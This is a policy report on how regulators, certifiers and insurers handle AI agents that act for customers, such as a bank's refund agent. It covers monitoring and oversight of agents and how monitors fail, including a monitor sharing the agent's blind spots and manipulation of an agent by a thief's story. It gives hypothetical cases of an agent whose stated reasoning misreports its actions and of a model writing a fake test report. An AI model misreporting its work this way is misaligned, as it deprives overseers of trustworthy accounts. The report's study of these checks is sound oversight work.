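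Technology companies may need the FCA's authorisation too. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that they could come under financial regulation as their agents start to arrange borrowing, facilitate payments and make investment decisions for consumers. Whether a company needs authorisation depends on what its agent does, whatever the company calls itself. Suppose an update lets a savings comparison app move the customer's money to the best account. This is a material change that calls for new tests, and the company may also need authorisation. The FCA plans to keep assessing such products as they change.

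### Singapore

Singapore has gone further than the United States or Britain in writing guidance for agents, but most of it is not legally binding. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial supervisor, proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions. The proposal explicitly covers agents and would have firms adjust their testing, human oversight and independent review to the risk of each use. A MAS official led the FSB's work on AI, which may help explain why the MAS and FSB texts are similar.

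Breaking a MAS guideline is not an offence, but MAS can take the breach into account when it judges how well a firm manages risk. A bank that MAS inspects regularly will probably take the guidelines more seriously than a firm that MAS rarely inspects.

IMDA's framework for agentic AI, described earlier, is voluntary and applies to any industry. It recommends testing whether agents complete tasks, follow policies and use their tools correctly, so it covers agents' actions more directly than the Consumer Duty does.

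The rules on incident reporting are stricter. Under a binding notice, a bank must tell MAS within one hour of discovering a system failure or security breach that has a severe and widespread effect on its operations or a material effect on its service to customers. Again, a small but steady number of wrong refunds might never reach that threshold.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has the strictest testing requirement in any of these four places, but it doesn't cover most customer-service agents. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" uses on a fixed list. In finance, the list includes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness and systems that price life and health insurance. An agent that decides whether to lend to a customer is therefore high-risk, while one that refunds a €12 fee generally isn't.

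The Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to test it before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. This is a better rule than the FSB's preference for advance thresholds "where possible", because a developer can't look at the results and then decide they were good enough. But the Act does not set the thresholds, so a developer could choose easy ones. For credit and insurance, it also lets the developer check its own compliance without an outside assessor.

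These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone them to December 2027. A simpler duty covers the refund agent. Since August 2026, developers have had to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious.

European banks must also follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025. It requires annual tests of the computer systems that support critical or important functions. The testers must be independent, although they can work for the bank. Banks must also report major incidents to their supervisor, normally within 24 hours of discovering them. The tests check whether systems can withstand attacks and failures, so a bank could pass them all even if its agent misunderstands the refund policy.

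For a bank's refund agent, the position in December 2026 is:

| Place | Must the bank test the agent's actions? | Must someone independent check? | Must the bank report incidents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No specific rule | No specific rule; the model guidance excludes agents | Serious disruption and cyber incidents |
| United Kingdom | No specific rule, but it must monitor customers' outcomes | Expected for models at some banks | Problems that could seriously harm customers |
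| Singapore | Guidance only | Guidance only | Severe system failures and security breaches |
| European Union | Only for resilience and security; the AI Act's testing duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet | Yes, for resilience and security tests of important systems | Major technology incidents |

None of the four requires the bank to count wrong refunds and report the total. A supervisor who wanted to know whether agents were getting better or worse would have to ask each bank, and the banks might count wrong refunds differently.

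### Distributors and consultancies

A wholesale distributor has no financial supervisor, and in most cases no law requires it to test its agent. The general law applies mainly after something has gone wrong. If an agent ships forty boxes instead of forty switches, the customer can rely on the contract, and the distributor has to correct the mistake whether or not it tested the agent.

Utah and California have made it harder for firms to blame AI for harm. Under a 2024 Utah law, a firm accused of breaking consumer protection rules cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement or carried out the act. California went further with a law that took effect in January 2026, which bars defendants in civil cases who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Neither law requires firms to test their AI, but both increase the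 financial risk of not testing it.

Advertising law can create a need for tests, but only when a company makes claims about how well its AI agent performs. The US Federal Trade Commission took action against DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", partly because the company had not tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. That case concerned answers rather than actions, but the same principle would require a distributor to have evidence before advertising an ordering agent as more accurate than its sales staff.

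Data protection law requires every kind of firm to report some incidents. In Britain and the EU, a distributor whose agent reveals a customer's personal details to someone else must generally tell the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the mistake is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A price list for another company usually contains no personal data, so the distributor wouldn't have to report leaking it under this rule, even if the leak cost that company far more.

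Many wholesalers give their customers trade credit, and an agent that handles credit can bring a distributor under stricter rules that wouldn't apply if it only took orders. If an agent in the EU assessed the creditworthiness of a plumber who trades in her own name, the Act would probably treat that use as high-risk, since she is an individual. In Britain, an agent that arranges loans for customers might make the distributor a credit broker, which can require FCA authorisation.

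Consultancies are subject to similar general law, plus whatever their clients put in the contract. A bank that follows the FSB's advice will ask the consultancy building its agent for test results, audit rights and notice of changes, so financial supervision can indirectly affect the consultancy. If the same consultancy builds an agent for a furniture wholesaler, it may face none of these demands, even though its staff already know how to meet them.

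### What human approval can catch

Supervisors in all four places treat human oversight as a main safeguard, and the FSB's final text relies on it more than the draft did. Human oversight works best when the reviewer can see the mistake in the request. For example, staff can easily stop a £1,200 refund for a £12 fee, or a payment to an account in someone else's name.

A reviewer can stop only the actions that the agent submits for approval. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, there is no payment to approve, so the reviewer never sees the case. If it reveals another customer's balance in the chat, the harm is done before anyone can intervene. The bank has to check a sample of refusals separately, and limit the records that the agent can read to prevent such disclosures.

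A reviewer also can't easily see a pattern spread over several cases. Suppose a thief finds a story that persuades the agent and uses it on thirty accounts, and the requests are divided equally among ten reviewers. Each reviewer sees three plausible refunds. Software that compares all thirty requests is much more likely to detect that the wording is nearly identical.

The draft lists several forms of oversight besides having a person approve every decision. A person may step in only when the agent reports low confidence or a customer becomes frustrated. Managers may set the agent's limits and leave individual decisions to it, which the FSB considers suitable for highly autonomous systems. Customers may also have a right to appeal to a person. Of the listed forms, only this one would reliably alert the bank to a wrong refusal, provided the customer appeals.

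### Why approval weakens at high volume

The Asian Banker's article on the June draft, *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, notes that an agent can take hundreds of steps towards a goal and make a mistake at any of them. If a person spent 15 seconds approving each of 200 steps, one case would take 50 minutes, probably longer than doing the work by hand. A person who approved only the last step would have to trust that the agent got the other 199 right.

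Approval also becomes harder as the agent improves. If a reviewer checks 100 refunds a day and 1% are wrong, she sees about one mistake a day, which gives her a reason to keep looking. If only 0.1% are wrong, she sees about one every two working weeks and may approve a thousand correct requests in a row between mistakes.

Suppose the reviewer's catch rate falls from 90% to 50% as a result. Out of 10,000 refunds, the number of mistakes that reach customers still falls from 10 to 5, so the bank is right to want the better agent. But the reviewer now stops 5 mistakes instead of 90, for the same amount of work. If the bank still describes her approval as its main safeguard, it overstates what her approval does.

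Staff may lose skill as well as attention. DIGIT lists deskilling among the risks in the final guidance. A new employee who has only approved an agent's refunds has never worked out a difficult one, such as a disputed fee on a joint account, and may not recognise a wrong answer. The bank could have reviewers handle some cases from scratch, without seeing the agent's proposal, and then compare their answers with the agent's. This takes time, but it keeps reviewers in practice and measures how often the agent is wrong.

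### The case for automated monitoring

The FSB draft accepts that banks with many agents may need AI to monitor them and alert people to problems. Some securities regulators are already experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems, according to The Asian Banker's report on a toolkit that IOSCO, their international organisation, finalised in May 2026.

The arithmetic favours this approach. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 refunds a month, of which 100 are wrong. A monitor catches 85% of the wrong ones, in line with the checkers described earlier. It also wrongly flags 2% of the good refunds:

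wrong refunds flagged = 100 × 0.85 = 85

good refunds flagged = 9,900 × 0.02 = 198

Staff now review 283 cases instead of 10,000. At three minutes each, this takes about 14 hours instead of 500. Nearly a third of these cases are wrong, so staff are likely to keep paying attention.

This advantage shrinks if the agent improves. With only 10 wrong refunds a month, the same monitor would flag eight or nine of them along with about 200 good ones. Only about 4% of the alerts would be real, and staff might start to dismiss them. The bank would need a more precise monitor, which it could build partly from simple programs. For example, a program that looks for two refunds of the same fee raises few false alarms.

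The monitor in the example misses 15 wrong refunds, and the bank needs a way to detect them. A random check of 500 cases that the monitor passed would have only about a 50% chance of including at least one. The misses may also have a common cause. If the monitor and the agent run on the same model, both may misread the same sentence of the refund policy, and the monitor will then approve the resulting wrong refunds. Using a different supplier's model should reduce this risk, though models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes. The bank also needs to test the monitor itself, by mixing deliberately wrong refunds with real ones.

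An automated monitor is faster than a person, which matters most at night. If an agent starts paying each refund twice at 2 a.m., a program can pause it after the third duplicate, while a reviewer who arrives at nine may find hundreds. Pausing the agent does little harm if customers can wait until morning for a refund. It would do more harm if the agent also helped people block stolen cards, so the bank should be able to stop refunds without pausing the whole agent.

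A firm can combine the AI monitors discussed in the draft with the human approval emphasized in the final text. Software can check every refund and stop the agent when something looks wrong, while people approve the few actions that are large, unusual or hard to reverse. Under the draft, the firm remains accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring.

Banks may not be ready to rely on this for their most autonomous agents. The Asian Banker reported that JPMorgan planned to deploy agents in 2026 that could work alone for hours, but that its chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, said longer-running agents were not yet ready for corporate use because of security concerns.

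### Flexible principles or firm rules?

In its draft, the FSB describes the practices as a menu that firms can adapt to their size and to the risk of each use, and says it does not mean to impose a prescriptive approach. Financial firms have an obvious reason to welcome this, since it lets them decide how much testing to do.

The FSB's experience supports that choice. If its June advice on synthetic employees had been a binding rule, banks might have spent four months adapting their personnel systems, and a legislature could have taken years to repeal it. A rule about testing could also become outdated. For example, if a law required agents to make a fixed sequence of tool calls, good agents that found a valid shortcut would fail.

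A firm can hardly fail to meet flexible principles, which is their weakness. A bank that tests its agent "proportionately" decides for itself what is proportionate. If it runs 20 test conversations and sincerely believes that is enough, its supervisor has no number to compare with the bank's.

Firms may also be poor judges of their own work. Chipo P, an individual respondent to the consultation, collected cases of errors in policy documents, audit reports and court filings written with AI, and states that outsiders found every one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because firms have no reason to announce errors they catch before publication. Chipo P also warns that firms may now use AI to carry out the FSB's governance practices. That concern is reasonable, since a language model can produce a convincing test report for an agent that nobody has tested. Even Deloitte, which sells assurance,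 missed errors in a review it wrote with AI for the Australian government.

Supervisors could let each bank choose its own test method but require it to record how many tests it ran, what failure rate it had decided in advance to accept, and what it found. This would be more specific than vague principles and less prescriptive than a detailed test manual. It would work equally well for next year's agents because it doesn't depend on how they are built. The EU's AI Act already includes a requirement to set thresholds in advance, although that requirement does not apply yet, so the idea is not too prescriptive for a legislature to adopt. Careful banks would have very little extra work, since they should have these records anyway.

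## What do existing certificates and insurance cover?

Where the law leaves testing to the firm, a buyer can ask for a certificate. Of the four certification schemes most relevant to AI agents, only AIUC-1 requires an outsider to test an agent's actions. The other three examine how a firm manages its AI or protects its computer systems.

### Certificates for the firm behind the agent

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage AI. An auditor applying it to a bank with an AI agent that issues refunds would check that the bank had assessed the agent's risks, put someone in charge of it and reviewed its performance. The auditor would not have to test the agent by requesting refunds, so a bank could follow its procedures and still release an agent that sometimes pays the wrong customer.

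The scope of these certificates can name an agent. *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope*, a guide from the American accounting firm Sensiba, gives sample wording for a company that sells a "Debra AI Agent solution". A certificate with that wording covers how the company manages Debra, but a buyer could easily take it as evidence of how Debra behaves.

Certifiers must also follow strict rules. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* summarises the requirements on impartiality and conflicts of interest for bodies that certify AI management systems. National accreditation bodies check that certifiers comply. India's NABCB, for example, uses its *F 456 Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which makes the certifier responsible for every decision to grant, refuse or suspend a certificate. A more general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, bars certifiers from selling consultancy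 on management systems.

In a SOC 2 examination, a licensed accountant checks a supplier's controls. It can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Security is compulsory, and the supplier chooses whether to add the others. SOC 2 is most useful against weaknesses like the one at Salesloft, where thieves found customers' keys in the supplier's systems.

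Processing integrity comes closest to action testing. It concerns whether a system handles data completely, accurately and with authorisation. A supplier can leave it out and still get a clean report. Even if the supplier includes it, the accountant doesn't have to check whether a language model applies the refund policy correctly.

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), which writes the SOC 2 criteria, proposed an update in October 2026. The draft adds points on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation and the risks of automated decisions. Comments close on 15 January 2027, and the new criteria would apply to examinations that start on or after 31 December 2027, though accountants could adopt them earlier. Most buyers will therefore not see them in a report until 2028.

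The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body, keeps a public registry of suppliers called STAR. At the first level of its AI scheme, suppliers answer a questionnaire about their own controls. A higher level adds ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Suppliers' own answers are weak evidence, but publishing them lets customers challenge false ones. The registry also lists AIUC-1 certificates as entries from a partner.

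NIST has no certificate for agents. The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out that NIST's general framework for AI risk offers guidance but no direct route to certification (Zeltser, *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*). NIST started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026, but buyers can't yet ask suppliers for a certificate based on it. NIST does influence certification indirectly, since AIUC-1 suggests using NIST's classification of attacks to plan adversarial tests.

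| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Are outside tests of tool calls compulsory? | Who sets the criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the firm manages AI | No | International standards bodies |
| SOC 2 | A supplier's controls over systems and data | No | AICPA |
| CSA's AI scheme | Answers to a questionnaire, plus ISO/IEC 42001 at a higher level | No | CSA |
| AIUC-1 | The controls and behaviour of a particular agent | Yes, at least every three months | AIUC |

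### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC launched its standard in 2025 and updates it every quarter. The July 2026 release has 51 requirements in six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. They range from keeping customers' data separate to preventing the use of AI for weapons. In its guide *What is AIUC-1*, ElevenLabs, a certified supplier of voice agents, counts 130 controls under these requirements, half of them mandatory.

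An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, but the supplier loses it unless the agent undergoes technical testing at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. An auditor accredited by AIUC checks the controls once a year. Sensiba, one of the accredited firms, says the auditor must review the live product's code, settings and logs as well as policies. AIUC runs the technical tests itself and issues the certificate.

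Two requirements in the reliability domain deal directly with tool calls. One of them, D003, requires safeguards against unauthorised actions, access to restricted information and decisions beyond the agent's intended scope. Its main controls allow only approved tools, check each call's inputs before it runs, limit the number and value of transactions, and log the calls. These are mostly limits in the software around the model. Human approval of sensitive actions is optional.

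D004 requires expert third parties to test, at least every three months, whether the agent can break those restrictions. *Third-party testing of tool calls*, a copy of the control on myctrl.tools, marks it as mandatory. The testers' report must describe the risks they tested, their methods and findings, and the supplier's progress in fixing the problems.

### A refund under D003 and D004

AIUC's response to the FSB illustrates these controls with a hypothetical agent that attempts an unauthorised refund or uses the wrong payment tool. For the bank's refund agent, which has a £50 limit, the process would work as follows.

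The bank first shows the auditor that the agent can call only approved tools and that the refund tool rejects anything above £50. It also shows the log of calls and any step at which staff approve a payment. An outside tester then tries to get the agent to break the rules, perhaps by pleading for a £60 refund or asking for another customer's balance. The final report gives the pass mark, the failures, the repairs and the results of retesting. It also lists the remaining risk, any conditions on release and the level of errors that should trigger action later. The bank decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

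This is a good sequence because it links a specific danger to a limit, a test of that limit and a decision. But the example is more demanding than D004. D004 requires the report to cover scope, results and repairs, but sets no pass mark, minimum number of tests or maximum failure rate. Two suppliers could therefore hold the same certificate after very different amounts of testing.

The failures named in D004 all involve an agent exceeding its authority. In the double refund, the agent used an approved tool and stayed below £50, so a tester looking for unauthorised actions might miss the error. An agent that wrongly refuses a refund doesn't exceed its authority.

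AIUC-1 also requires outside tests of the risks on a supplier's own list, so a supplier can have such mistakes tested by listing them. But the supplier decides what goes on the list, and even this requirement refers to "high-risk outputs". The mix of six kinds of outside test that AIUC-1 requires suits a chatbot better than an agent that moves money. Four concern outputs, such as harmful or invented answers. One covers adversarial attacks, which can include malicious tool calls, and the sixth, D004, covers tool calls in general.

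Some useful safeguards are optional. A supplier doesn't have to record every step of an agent's work, including the inputs and result of each tool call. An investigator would need that record to explain the double refund. The supplier also doesn't have to give users a way to pause or stop the agent, although the mandatory plans for handling failures suggest a way to freeze the system.

The agent can also change between tests. AIUC-1 requires a named person to approve important changes, such as a new model, and the supplier to test them internally before release. But outside testers may not see the new version for up to three months. In that time, an agent that handles 10,000 refund requests a month could handle 30,000.

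For changes that aren't on its list, the standard's example of one that needs approval is a 10% shift in test performance. That threshold is too loose for payments. A drop in an agent's success rate from 99% to 95% would be well under 10%, but it would raise mistakes from 100 to 500 per 10,000 requests.

### Who holds a certificate?

Most of the publicly announced certificates belong to suppliers, including Intercom, for its customer-service agent Fin, and ElevenLabs, for voice agents that businesses use in customer support and sales. Fieldguide (2026), which sells software to auditors and advisers, announced its certificate in May. BlackLine, whose software handles companies' financial operations, announced its own in November (Bramwell, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, 2026).

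KPMG says it is the first of the four largest accounting firms to have a certified "AI capability". Its certificate shows that consultancies can have their own AI certified, which is useful because they sell such checks to others. None of these certificate holders is a bank or a wholesale distributor.

The public record doesn't always identify what AIUC certified. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for UiPath* (2026) shows that UiPath, an automation company, has held a certificate since 26 February. According to the listing, AIUC-1 applies to "a specific AI system or product", but the entry doesn't name the one certified or include its tools, model version or test results.

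UiPath's customers use its software to build their own agents. A bank that used it to build a refund agent couldn't tell from the listing whether the testers had examined anything similar. Even a detailed certificate wouldn't mean that the bank's own set-up had been tested, as AIUC acknowledges. UiPath may give buyers a fuller report in private, so it's worth asking for one.

### Zeltser's objections

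Zeltser considers an AIUC-1 report useful evidence that somebody tested controls specific to agents. His objections concern who makes the decisions.

The supplier chooses which agent to certify and which tools and data to include. A supplier with one agent that looks up fees and another that refunds them could certify only the first. Sigman (2026) writes in *What is AIUC-1?* that firms with several agents typically start with the riskiest. This is sensible, but a supplier that wants a certificate quickly has a reason to start with the agent that is easiest to certify.

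AIUC-1 also doesn't define "agent". AIUC proposed a definition to the FSB in July 2026, but the requirements it submitted at the same time don't contain one. Recraft describes itself as the first AI image-generation company to earn the certificate. Its product may include agents, but software that only produces a picture on request has little in common with software that issues refunds. The missing definition would matter much less if every public certificate listed the tools the testers examined, because a buyer who read "can issue refunds up to £50" wouldn't need to know what the supplier calls an agent.

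The supplier also chooses and pays its auditor. Auditors want repeat business, and Zeltser says promises of "fast and easy" reports have already damaged confidence in SOC 2. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same problem, since firms choose and pay those certifiers too. AIUC-1 is partly protected because the auditor doesn't run the technical tests, so a lenient auditor wouldn't help an agent that fails them.

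But this protection gives AIUC a lot of power. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. No outside body accredits AIUC, whereas national bodies oversee the firms that certify to ISO/IEC 42001. Zeltser cites Zack Korman, who argues that this arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step.

Another conflict of interest is that AIUC helps to repair the systems it judges. According to Sigman, its team first looks for gaps in the supplier's controls, then helps to close them, and then tests the agent. Sigman works for Schellman, the first accredited auditor, which earns fees from these audits and has no obvious reason to make the scheme look bad. AIUC's help can make the agent safer, but it puts AIUC in a similar position to the consultancy that tests a refund agent it built. ISO/IEC 17021-1 tries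 to prevent this kind of conflict in the certification of management systems.

AIUC gained an established partner in October 2026, when the AICPA joined it in offering an AI assurance certification (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The certification combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The two complement each other well, because SOC 2 examines the supplier's general controls and AIUC-1 tests its agent. The partnership would resolve the objection about AIUC's power only if someone outside AIUC could overrule its test results or certificates.

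### Would insurance losses keep AIUC careful?

Zeltser compares AIUC with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies paid the agencies to rate their debt, which gave the agencies a reason to be generous. AIUC's founders reply that their business would lose money on claims if they certified unsafe agents.

This is a real difference, since a rating agency did not have to pay investors when a highly rated bond failed. Underwriters Laboratories, founded in 1894, is also an encouraging precedent. Insurers backed it because they wanted to know which electrical products were likely to start fires, and its tests became widely trusted. But it did not sell the insurance itself, and fires were common enough to show whether its tests worked.

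How strong AIUC's incentive is depends on how much of a loss it would bear:

expected cost of a lenient certificate = added chance of a claim × size of the claim × AIUC's share of the loss

As an invented example, suppose AIUC earns $50,000 from a supplier, and a weakness it overlooks adds two percentage points to the yearly chance of a $10 million claim. If AIUC bears the whole loss, the expected cost is $200,000, and it should refuse the certificate. If other insurers bear 80%, AIUC's expected cost falls to $40,000, and the certificate is profitable.

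Other insurers probably bear much of the risk. Neely (2026) reports in *AIUC $40m* that AIUC has raised $40 million, and repeats the warning that a $20 coding agent could cause $200 million of damage, which AIUC could not cover with the money it has raised. AIUC collects the certification fee now, and although it would still suffer if its partners lost money and stopped trusting its tests, that could take years.

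The incentive also applies only to losses that lead to claims. A supplier can hold a certificate without buying AIUC's insurance, and an insurer pays nothing for wrong refusals that customers never notice.

An insurer with a strong incentive to assess a risk carefully can still misjudge it. Before 2008, specialist bond insurers such as Ambac and MBIA guaranteed mortgage investments with their own money, and they lost billions. The founders' reply is a fair answer to the charge that AIUC has no stake in the result, but it doesn't show that AIUC's tests are good enough. AIUC could provide better evidence by publishing how many certified agents later caused losses and how many agents failed the tests.

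### What insurance pays for

A firm may already have several policies that seem relevant to an AI agent. Their wording varies, but the usual gaps are easy to see:

| Policy | What it usually covers | A loss it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injuries, damaged property and claims such as defamation | A wrong payment that causes only financial loss |
| Cyber | Break-ins and stolen data | A wrong payment without a break-in |
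| Professional or technology liability | Clients' claims that a service was faulty | Money the firm itself loses on double refunds |
| Crime | Theft and some kinds of payment fraud | A payment by a deceived agent, if the policy covers only deceived employees |

Some insurers are making the exclusions explicit. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, an insurance group, had already drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies, which applies to almost any use of AI. A firm that puts an agent in front of customers should therefore check its policies at every renewal, because it may lose cover it had last year.

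Other insurers sell cover designed for AI. ElevenLabs obtained a policy that covers the actions of voice agents its customers deploy, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. ElevenLabs says certification allowed "leading insurers" to offer this cover. A bank that uses one of these agents would still need to know whether the policy pays the bank or only ElevenLabs, and whether it still applies if the bank has added its own payment tool to the agent.

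Insurance of any kind is a poor remedy for small, frequent mistakes. If the refund agent wrongly pays 300 refunds of £12 in a month, the bank loses £3,600. Under most business policies, the firm bears the first part of any loss, often tens of thousands of pounds, so the insurer would pay nothing. Air Canada's C$812 loss would also have fallen below that level. Insurance is more useful against rare disasters, such as an agent sending thousands of payments to a thief overnight.

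### Pricing without a record of losses

Insurers normally estimate premiums from past claims. A car insurer can use data on millions of drivers, but there is little comparable data on AI agents that act for customers, because these agents have existed for only a few years and firms often settle disputes over the agents' mistakes privately.

If an insurer has covered 100 similar agents for a year without a claim, the chance of a claim could still be as high as 3% a year for each agent, by the rule of three. If a typical claim costs $1 million, the expected cost per agent is anywhere from almost nothing to $30,000 a year. The insurer has little basis for choosing a price within that range, so it has to rely on tests, a low payout limit, or a large safety margin.

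AIUC's certification process put ElevenLabs' agents through more than 5,000 simulated attacks on subjects ranging from privacy to societal harm. An insurer can use the results to compare two agents, but it can't estimate claims from them without also knowing how often real customers attack, how many attempts each attacker makes and how much a successful attack costs.

A shared fault is even harder to price. Suppose an insurer covers 100 agents, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. The expected total loss is $1 million a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of ten or more agents failing in the same year is less than one in ten million. But if all the agents run on the same model and the same faulty update breaks them all, the insurer faces a 1% yearly chance of losing $100 million.

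ElevenLabs' platform powers more than three million agents. A fault that cost an average of $100 per agent would cost more than $300 million in total. An insurer can reduce this risk by limiting how much cover it sells for agents on any one model, much as a home insurer avoids covering every house on the same flood plain.

### Has insurance led firms to test more?

Neely argues that insurance premiums come to serve as an audit, because an insurer that charges more for a risky agent disciplines the deployer faster than a government framework can. He also argues that companies can't deploy an agent if no insurer will cover it.

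The first part of this argument is plausible if the premium depends on the agent's safety. If fixing a weakness costs $20,000 and lowers the premium by $30,000 a year, a firm has a good reason to fix it. But an insurer that can't distinguish a safe agent from a risky one will charge about the same for both, which removes that reason. The claim about uninsurable agents is too strong, because a large bank can pay for most mistakes itself and no general rule requires it to insure an agent before release.

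Cyber insurance offers some support for Neely. After ransomware attacks became expensive around 2020, many insurers began to require firms to use a second login check, such as a code sent to a phone. However, the insurers acted only after heavy losses, and they could verify the measure fairly easily. It is much harder to check on an application form whether an agent handles joint accounts correctly.

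Some policies give firms a direct reason to keep testing. In 2025, Armilla, an AI insurance company, began offering cover through the Lloyd's of London market for AI systems that perform worse than expected. Its chief executive gave the example of a chatbot that gives correct information 95% of the time at first but only 85% of the time later. To claim for such a decline, a firm needs a reliable measurement from the start and others from later on. The policy would be little help to a firm whose agent was only 85% accurate from the start.

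Insurance can also make a firm less careful, since the insurer pays for part of the damage. Insurers try to prevent this by making the firm pay part of each loss and by refusing claims if the firm misdescribed its controls.

ElevenLabs is the clearest example of a firm whose agents underwent extensive tests before it obtained cover. It may have wanted the certificate even without the insurance, since Zeltser notes that demand from buyers is the strongest reason for a supplier to seek one. Nobody has published a comparison of how much insured and uninsured firms test their agents. Insurers could use their records to check whether firms that bought cover ran more tests or fixed more faults in the following year than similar firms that didn't.

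## What would an adequate standard and audit have to contain?

An adequate audit would examine an agent as the firm has set it up, test it against a pass mark chosen in advance, and expire when the system changes. Many of the most detailed proposals came from the consultation on the FSB's June draft. The FSB lists more than 120 respondents, most of them banks, trade associations and companies that sell AI or advice about it. Assessors would earn money from more audits and banks would pay for them, so neither group is neutral. Few respondents estimated costs, so most of the cost figures below are rough calculations.

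### The configured system and its limits

AIUC would have assessors examine the whole agentic system and the limits within which it operates. In its *Response to Consultation*, EthicAI (2026), a British company that assesses other firms' AI, also asks for evidence about each use of AI. It recommends comparing the scope approved for an agent with how the agent is used over time. For example, a bank might approve a refund agent for personal accounts, and another department might later connect it to business accounts without seeking new approval.

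Ramasamy Seranthaiya (2026), who works on software architecture at Amazon's cloud business but responded in a personal capacity, argues that software should enforce an agent's envelope and that any other agent it starts should inherit that envelope. Otherwise an agent with a £50 refund limit could start another with no limit.

Auditing each deployment costs more than auditing the model. If 200 banks buy the same refund agent, they need 200 audits instead of one audit of the supplier. Banks may also struggle to get the information they need. GFMA points out that most of the language models banks use come from a few suppliers, which don't share their training data or testing methods, and that banks may lack the bargaining power to demand more information.

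That objection is strong against an audit that has to look inside the model, but weaker against one that tests what the agent does, because the bank can see its own tools, permissions and logs. The 200 banks could also share the cost of checking the supplier through pooled audits, with each bank assessing only its own set-up, as AIUC suggests.

Assessors also need to state what they couldn't check and what evidence they would need to check it. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) describes a prototype AI auditor that does this by marking settings it can't inspect as unverified and listing the evidence needed to confirm them.

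### Pass marks set before testing

AIUC wants the evidence for a high-risk agent to include acceptance criteria, and people outside the development team to challenge them. A useful pass mark specifies the failure rate the firm will accept, the number of tests and the number of failures allowed.

Suppose a bank wants to be 95% confident that its refund agent makes fewer than one mistake per 1,000 requests. By the rule of three, it needs 3,000 tests without a failure. To allow one failure it needs about 4,750 tests, and to allow two it needs about 6,300. If the bank doesn't set the number of tests and allowed failures in advance, it can see one failure in 3,000 tests and decide that this is close enough.

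The assessor also has to see every run. An agent that makes exactly one mistake per 1,000 requests has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. If the bank runs ten such sets of tests and reports only the best, the chance that at least one is clean is about 40%:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

The main cost is paying staff to work out the right result for each case. At five minutes each, 3,000 cases take 250 hours.

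But a firm that sets its own pass mark can choose an easy one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting auditors define the measures and criteria. The proposal concerns developers of the most capable models. Two of its contributors work at AIUC. For a refund agent, the bank could choose the acceptable failure rate, because it knows what a mistake costs, and the assessor could choose the tests. The bank should then publish the rate so that customers can decide whether, say, one wrong refund in 1,000 is good enough.

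### Unauthorised and cascading actions

AIUC would test for unauthorised tool calls, leaked data, unreliable actions and problems between agents. EthicAI would first sort an agent's actions by whether the firm can undo them, and require approval or gradual execution for those the firm can't undo. The firm would then trace how a wrong action could spread through connected systems before anyone contained it.

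Seranthaiya considers the hand-off between agents the riskiest point, because the second agent often lacks the context to question what it receives. For example, a customer writes, "I think you may have charged me twice." The first agent summarises this as "customer charged twice", and the second issues a refund without checking the account. An assessor can test for this by inserting plausible false statements at each hand-off and checking whether any later step catches them.

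These tests need a copy of every connected system, which may be expensive at a bank with old software. Nobody can test every combination either, since ten systems with five states each have almost ten million. The Global Federation of Insurance Associations (GFIA, 2026) warns against setting expectations for new kinds of AI that may be "difficult to operationalise" at this stage. But EthicAI's sorting makes the work manageable, because the assessor can start from the few irreversible actions and work backwards to what could trigger them.

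### Records of what the agent did

The FSB warned in its draft that a model's displayed reasoning may not show how the model acted, but AIUC found three places, including the advice on monitoring, where the draft relied on that reasoning. AIUC would instead rely on a record of the agent's inputs and outputs, the documents it retrieved, its tool calls and their results, the permissions it used, the rules that blocked or allowed each step, people's approvals and overrides, and the consequences. RGP (2026), a consultancy, would also have firms keep model versions, test results and incident records.

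Suppose the refund agent pays a stranger. In its reasoning, the agent wrote that it had checked the customer's identity and chosen her account, but the tool calls show that it ran the identity check on one account and sent the refund to another. An investigator who trusted the reasoning would look for the fault in the wrong place.

An agent's reasoning can still contain clues that its tool calls don't. For example, it may include a note that the customer's story seems false, even though the agent then makes the payment. AIUC would let firms keep summaries of the reasoning as unverified explanations. That seems right, since an investigator can use such a note as a lead and check it against the log.

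Logs have weaknesses of their own. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade evidence by who could have altered it:

| Grade | Evidence | Who could still falsify it unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | The agent, the firm or the supplier |
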